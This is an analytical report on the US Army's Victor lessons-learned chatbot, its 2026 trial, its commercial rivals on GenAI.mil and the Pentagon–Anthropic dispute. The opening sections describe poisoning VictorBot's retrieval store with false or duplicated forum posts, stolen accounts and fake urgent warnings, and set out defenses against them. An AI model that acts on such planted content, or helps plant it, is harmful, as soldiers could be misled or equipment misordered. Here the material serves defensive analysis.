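To affect an answer, a false post would only have to rank among the few passages that the model receives for that question. If Victor held only two genuine reports on a subject, a single false one would make up a third of the evidence. An enemy could also post the same claim twice to exploit the preference for repeated claims that Schuster and colleagues found in language models.

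The first defense is to control who can write to the store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes systems that set separate permissions for reading and writing each document. For example, every soldier might be able to post on the forum, while only the doctrine office could add or change a manual. Verified identities would let the Army question an author, block a stolen account and count ten posts by one person as one opinion. They wouldn't prevent honest mistakes or stop a disloyal soldier from posting falsehoods. Victor would also take in reports from other databases, so an intruder who could edit the least protected one might get false information to every user.

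Victor is harder to moderate than CavNet, where lawyers could read every post because it mainly served one division. Victor is for the whole Army. One compromise would be to publish posts on the forum immediately, so soldiers could discuss new ideas the same day, but keep them out of VictorBot's answers until a specialist or a second unit had confirmed them. Urgent warnings, like the one about the rigged posters in Baghdad, would need an exception and an "unconfirmed" label. An enemy could exploit that exception by posting a false warning to keep patrols off a safe road.

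Ranking official sources above forum posts would guard against a false post when a manual already gives the right answer, but not when the post is about a new kind of drone that no manual covers. Counting how many separate units support a report would help in that case. An attacker with several stolen accounts could still pose as several units, so someone would have to contact the units before treating a surprising technique as confirmed.

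### Chatbots that can act

Bad information becomes more dangerous when an AI agent can act on it through other programs and networks. IBTimes UK quoted Paul Scharre as telling WIRED that "agentic AI raises this whole new set of challenges around security". If a false post gives the wrong battery for a radio, VictorBot might repeat the mistake to a soldier, who could still notice it, but an agent connected to the supply system might order 400 of the wrong batteries.

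The Army has described Victor only as a system for finding and explaining information. Reese said it would help officials determine what needed to change and leave the decisions to people. When Nielsen called it a "personalized mission partner", he was talking about giving soldiers customized answers, though the phrase could suggest an agent. Neither man described Victor ordering parts, sending commands or changing records in other systems.

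If the Army later gave VictorBot such powers, it would have to decide whose access rights the chatbot used. An agent with wider rights than the soldier asking could fetch a restricted report for him or change a record he wasn't allowed to change. Limiting the agent to the soldier's rights would prevent that, and requiring his approval before each action would give him a chance to catch a mistake such as the wrong battery.

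## The trial, the planned release and the commercial rivals, May to December 2026

On 30 July 2026, *From Vision to Victory* (Monteleone, 2026), a set of slides from the Army's Transformation and Training Command, listed "modernizing lessons learned through Victor" as one of nine current efforts, alongside recruiting and the reform of military education. On 5 August, the Army announced that a first group of users had the app.

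### The first users

The announcement calls Victor "mobile-first", meaning it is designed for phones before desktop computers. The U.S. Army gave the app to "an initial group of innovators", both soldiers and Army civilians, and planned to use their comments to improve it before launching it to the whole force in the fall. It did not publish how many people were in the group, how it chose them, or what test results would delay the launch. If the testers volunteered, they are probably better at wording questions, and more patient with poor answers, than the average user will be.

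The announcement twice justifies Victor by the pressure on combat leaders to make "split-second, critical decisions", but a chatbot on a phone is badly suited to those. A platoon leader under fire would have to take out the phone, type a question, wait, read the answer and ideally open the source. Victor is better suited to the announcement's other examples, such as preparing for a training event or planning an operation, when a leader has hours or days.

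Paul Reese gave more detail later that month at TechNet Augusta, the AFCEA conference where he described the plan to compare doctrine with soldiers' observations. Victor was still a prototype, according to AFCEA. The people trying it and working on the user experience came from the operational force and from the Transformation and Training Command's centers of excellence, which run the schools for branches such as infantry and artillery. The team was only starting to load the databases that week, and the Army intended to begin releasing Victor in October.

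The first testers therefore probably used an app that held little of the material it was meant to search. They could report a confusing menu or a slow reply, but they couldn't test whether VictorBot would pick the right report from the full collection. That task gets harder as each new database adds similar passages, so good reviews in August would be weak evidence of good answers after the release.

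### 500 repositories or 1,600 databases

Reese said the Army had identified more than 1,600 databases containing after-action reviews, professional papers, doctrine and course plans. But in April, IBTimes UK had quoted Alex Miller's figure of more than 500 repositories and said they were already feeding the system. If Victor had 500 sources in April, it is odd that the team was just starting to load them in August.

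The most likely explanation is that the prototype Miller showed WIRED ran on copies of some of the material, and that the team started over when it built the release version. Developers often do this because a demonstration doesn't need complete data or working access rules.

Miller might also have meant 500 repositories that the team had found or could reach, in which case the team had found another 1,100 by August. Reporters could easily have missed that distinction. Or the two officials may have been counting different things. A single repository, such as the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, might contain several databases, so 500 repositories and 1,600 databases could be the same collection. The Army has not explained the difference, so 1,600 is best read as the number of databases it wants to include rather than the number VictorBot can search.

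The schedule was tight, since loading 1,600 databases in ten weeks would mean loading 32 every working day. Software could do much of the loading if many of the databases are on one system, such as SharePoint. Getting permission from each owner, checking who may read what and removing duplicates would take longer. When the Pentagon introduced its common lessons database in 2008, the owners of more than 30 older systems were slow to give them up, and Victor has about fifty times as many to deal with. The Army could have started the release in October with a fraction of the databases, as long as VictorBot showed soldiers which collections it had not searched.

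### Measuring whether soldiers follow doctrine

Reese wants Victor to answer questions and also to show where much of the force ignores doctrine. It would make the same comparison for the Army's training courses and for the schools that officers and sergeants attend during their careers. Headquarters could then see that a course still teaches a drill that units have abandoned, and change the course.

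A forum is a poor way to measure how many soldiers do something, because people post about what is unusual. Suppose 10 percent of radio crews ignore the manual's advice on where to put an antenna, and that those crews are nine times as likely to post about it as crews that follow the manual. The share of posts describing crews that ignore the manual would be:

(0.10 × 9) ÷ (0.10 × 9 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.50, or 50%

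Headquarters might conclude from the forum that half the Army had rejected the advice, and rewrite a manual that nine in ten crews were using without trouble. Reports from the combat training centers would be a better basis for revisions, since observers there watch every unit, including those with no complaints. Headquarters could still use the forum to identify which manuals to check.

The profiles that soldiers would build on their phones raise a related difficulty. Reese gave the example of drone techniques, which Victor would tailor to a jungle or to Alaska and replace when the soldier moved. If crews in Alaska ignore a manual because batteries fail in the cold, an Army-wide average could hide the problem. Breaking the figures down by theater would help, though a small specialty might have only two or three reports from each theater.

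### No public sign of the release

By early December, there were no public reports that the Army had released Victor to the whole force, and no public user figures or accounts of problems. Fall runs until 21 December, so the Army had not yet missed the date in its August announcement, though October had passed.

The Army publicized the trial in the month it began, so it would probably also have announced a launch to roughly a million soldiers. A delay or a gradual release therefore seems more likely than a full launch that nobody reported, though the Army may have told soldiers by internal e-mail and seen no need for a press release. Either way, the Army has little time to decide whether to continue the contract, whose first period ends on 29 January 2027. If the release slipped into December, officials would have less than two months of ordinary use to judge it by.

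### GenAI.mil

Soldiers who want a chatbot already have several. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors on 9 December 2025. Google's Gemini was its only model at first. The War Department (2025) announced that Gemini could retrieve documents and check its answers against Google Search, and that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Miller's main argument for trusting VictorBot was one the Pentagon had made for this commercial product four months earlier.

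Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to staff that AI "should be your teammate" and that he expected everyone to log in to the site and make it part of their work immediately, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the site had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July.

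James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the same total on 22 September. He said about 500,000 of the 1.7 million were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). But the headline of an article two days later, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), gives a higher figure for one week than Mazol gave for the whole period since the site's launch. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, as it had hardly changed since July, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people. Even the lower figure is more than half of the Pentagon's personnel.

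Mazol contrasted this with the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025. By his count, roughly 80,000 people in the department then used generative AI, on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. The comparison understates how widely those tools came to be used. NIPRGPT, the laboratory's chatbot, passed 700,000 users before the Air Force closed it in December 2025, so much of the growth Mazol described came before GenAI.mil.

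### ChatGPT Mil

On 31 August 2026, the month of the Victor trial, the Pentagon added two more models to GenAI.mil: Grok, supplied by Starshield AI, and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for controlled unclassified information. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quoted an unnamed defense official who preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

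Getting a commercial model approved for this data is slow. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it arrived almost two months later than that. A former defense official told Nextgov that such preparation was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. Victor went from a signed contract to its first users in about the time it took to prepare ChatGPT Mil. The Army has not said which security checks Victor passed, and a small trial might need fewer than a service for 3 million people.

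Both new products overlap with Victor. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up with their own instructions and files. The Pentagon promised that Grok would offer "reusable playbooks that capture and scale institutional knowledge". A brigade's staff could load its after-action reviews into one of these tools and have its own small VictorBot within a day. That would help the brigade, but a captain in another brigade might never learn that it existed, which is the problem Lt. Col. Nielsen wants Victor to solve.

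In September GenAI.mil handled nothing above controlled unclassified information, although Mazol said the Pentagon would also put the leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they didn't want the models on the site used in combat. OpenAI's reason was that ChatGPT needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. VictorBot could have the same problem in the field.

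Computing power may become scarce at headquarters as well. "We don't have the capacity," said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as quoted by Harper. He wanted the department to cut running costs by choosing models of the right size for each job. That favors something like Victor, because a small model that only has to summarize eight passages could be much cheaper to run than the largest commercial models.

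### The dispute with Anthropic

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon had planned to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, but a dispute with Claude's maker, Anthropic, ended that plan. The dispute is a recent example of what can go wrong when the military depends on a model that a company controls.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information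 officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who wrote the supporting memo, pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It gave the court press reports that described the company raising concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

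Anthropic replied that it had no back door and no remote "kill switch". It also argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public views on AI safety and had not given it a proper chance to respond before acting.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the label under the older and narrower law, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, under a 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority found that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. It reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude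 through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

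In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

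Whoever wins, the dispute shows that the Army can lose a model because the supplier restricts or withdraws it, as the Pentagon feared, or because the Pentagon bans the supplier, as happened here. The 180 days after 6 March ended on 2 September, a few weeks into the Victor trial. Any team that had built a chatbot on Claude would have had to replace the model by then.

Anthropic's two restrictions would hardly have affected VictorBot, a tool for finding old reports about antennas and command posts. Hegseth's ultimatum came too late to explain why the Army started Victor, but the dispute now gives the Army a reason to care who controls the model.

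### Whose system is it?

The Army is buying Victor from Torch.AI, although Victor is often presented as the Army's alternative to commercial AI. The choice is therefore between two commercial arrangements, one built around the Army's reports and the other around the largest companies' models.

| | Victor | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Torch.AI; maker of the language model not published | Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI |
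| Users | A test group of unpublished size | 1.7 million or more |
| Material it searches | More than 1,600 Army databases, if all are loaded | The web, Pentagon policy documents and files that users add |
| Most sensitive data allowed | Not published | Controlled unclassified information |
| Soldiers' forum | Yes | None described |

Keeping data away from AI companies is the weakest reason to prefer Victor. OpenAI promises that what staff enter on GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and does not train its public or commercial models. This is only the company's assurance, but the Army would need a similar one from Torch and from any company that supplies Torch with a model. A stronger reason is that Victor's builders can concentrate on the Army's own reports. These need careful labels for date, place, equipment and access, and Google has no particular reason to do work such as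 finding out which of two jammer manuals is current.

The cost is harder to compare, because the Pentagon has not published what the Army's share of GenAI.mil costs. If the Army spends the full $43.9 million on Victor over five years, it will spend an average of about $8.8 million a year. With 75,000 users, as many as CamoGPT had, that would be about $117 per user each year. If only 5,000 soldiers used it regularly, it would be almost $1,800 each, and the Army would have to show that their questions were unusually valuable. These figures also exclude the time that soldiers and specialists spend writing and checking posts.

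The large companies have a clear lead in the quality of their language models. Lauren Kahn told WIRED that "the big labs are obviously going to have a comparative advantage", and expected that if Victor matured, the Army might bring in a major AI company to develop it further. The Army's own experience supports her view, since a free general model did about as well on questions from Army courses as TRACLM, a model of similar size that Army analysts had fine-tuned on Army publications.

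But a better model would fix only some of VictorBot's mistakes. In the February test of news chatbots, more than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the search missed the right source. If Victor has the same weakness, the Army would gain more from better labels and search than from a new contract with OpenAI or Google. A stronger model from one of the largest companies might improve the search too, because it would be better at rewording a vague question before looking for reports.

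Kahn expected Victor to prove useful first for administrative work, but GenAI.mil already offers three leading models for that. A soldier who needs a memo therefore has little reason to open Victor. He would have more reason to use it to find out what another unit learned about a radio, or to ask the people who were there. If most early questions are about paperwork such as travel forms, the Army will have paid for a chatbot that largely duplicates GenAI.mil.

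The Army doesn't have to choose one system permanently. Torch could keep the reports, the access rules and the forum, and send the selected passages to whichever approved model does best. The team could replace a banned or outdated model without changing the soldiers' posts. This is fairly easy with retrieval but harder with fine-tuning, because the contractor would have to repeat the training and the tests for each new model. An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier it can't easily leave.

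The Army would have the most control if it ran an open model on its own computers, because no company could withdraw that copy or suddenly change it. But the model would become outdated, and the Army would need its own staff to test and install replacements, as CamoGPT's team of eight did. The Army would also still depend on Torch for the software around the model, unless the contract lets it keep running that software without the company.

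### The rules for a chatbot that only advises

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, its best-known rule on military AI, does not cover VictorBot. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets extra reviews for many such weapons. VictorBot finds reports and writes answers. Even if a soldier asked it which targets matter most to a division, a person bound by the law of war would still have to choose one and order the attack. The directive could apply if the Army connected the chatbot to a weapon's targeting software, which it has not proposed.

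Broader rules apply to software that only gives advice. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, covering both combat and non-combat uses. The principles make staff responsible for how they develop and use AI, and call for systems whose methods and sources people can inspect. They also require testing throughout a system's life, within clearly defined uses. VictorBot's citations should help people inspect its sources. Defining its uses is harder, because soldiers can ask it anything. A test on radio maintenance would reveal little about how well it answers questions on hiding a command post, so the Army would have to test each subject separately or tell soldiers which ones it had not tested.

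Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT Mil all met Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for controlled unclassified information. That standard concerns whether a cloud service can protect the data, so a chatbot could meet it and still name the wrong battery for a radio.

Army policy makes commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, so a platoon leader who acts on a bad answer from VictorBot is still responsible for the result. Reese likewise said that Victor would leave decisions to humans. The rule is clear, but it could be unfair if the Army urges soldiers to use a chatbot every day and gives them no time to open its sources. The Army has not published which tests VictorBot must pass before its general release or who must approve the results.
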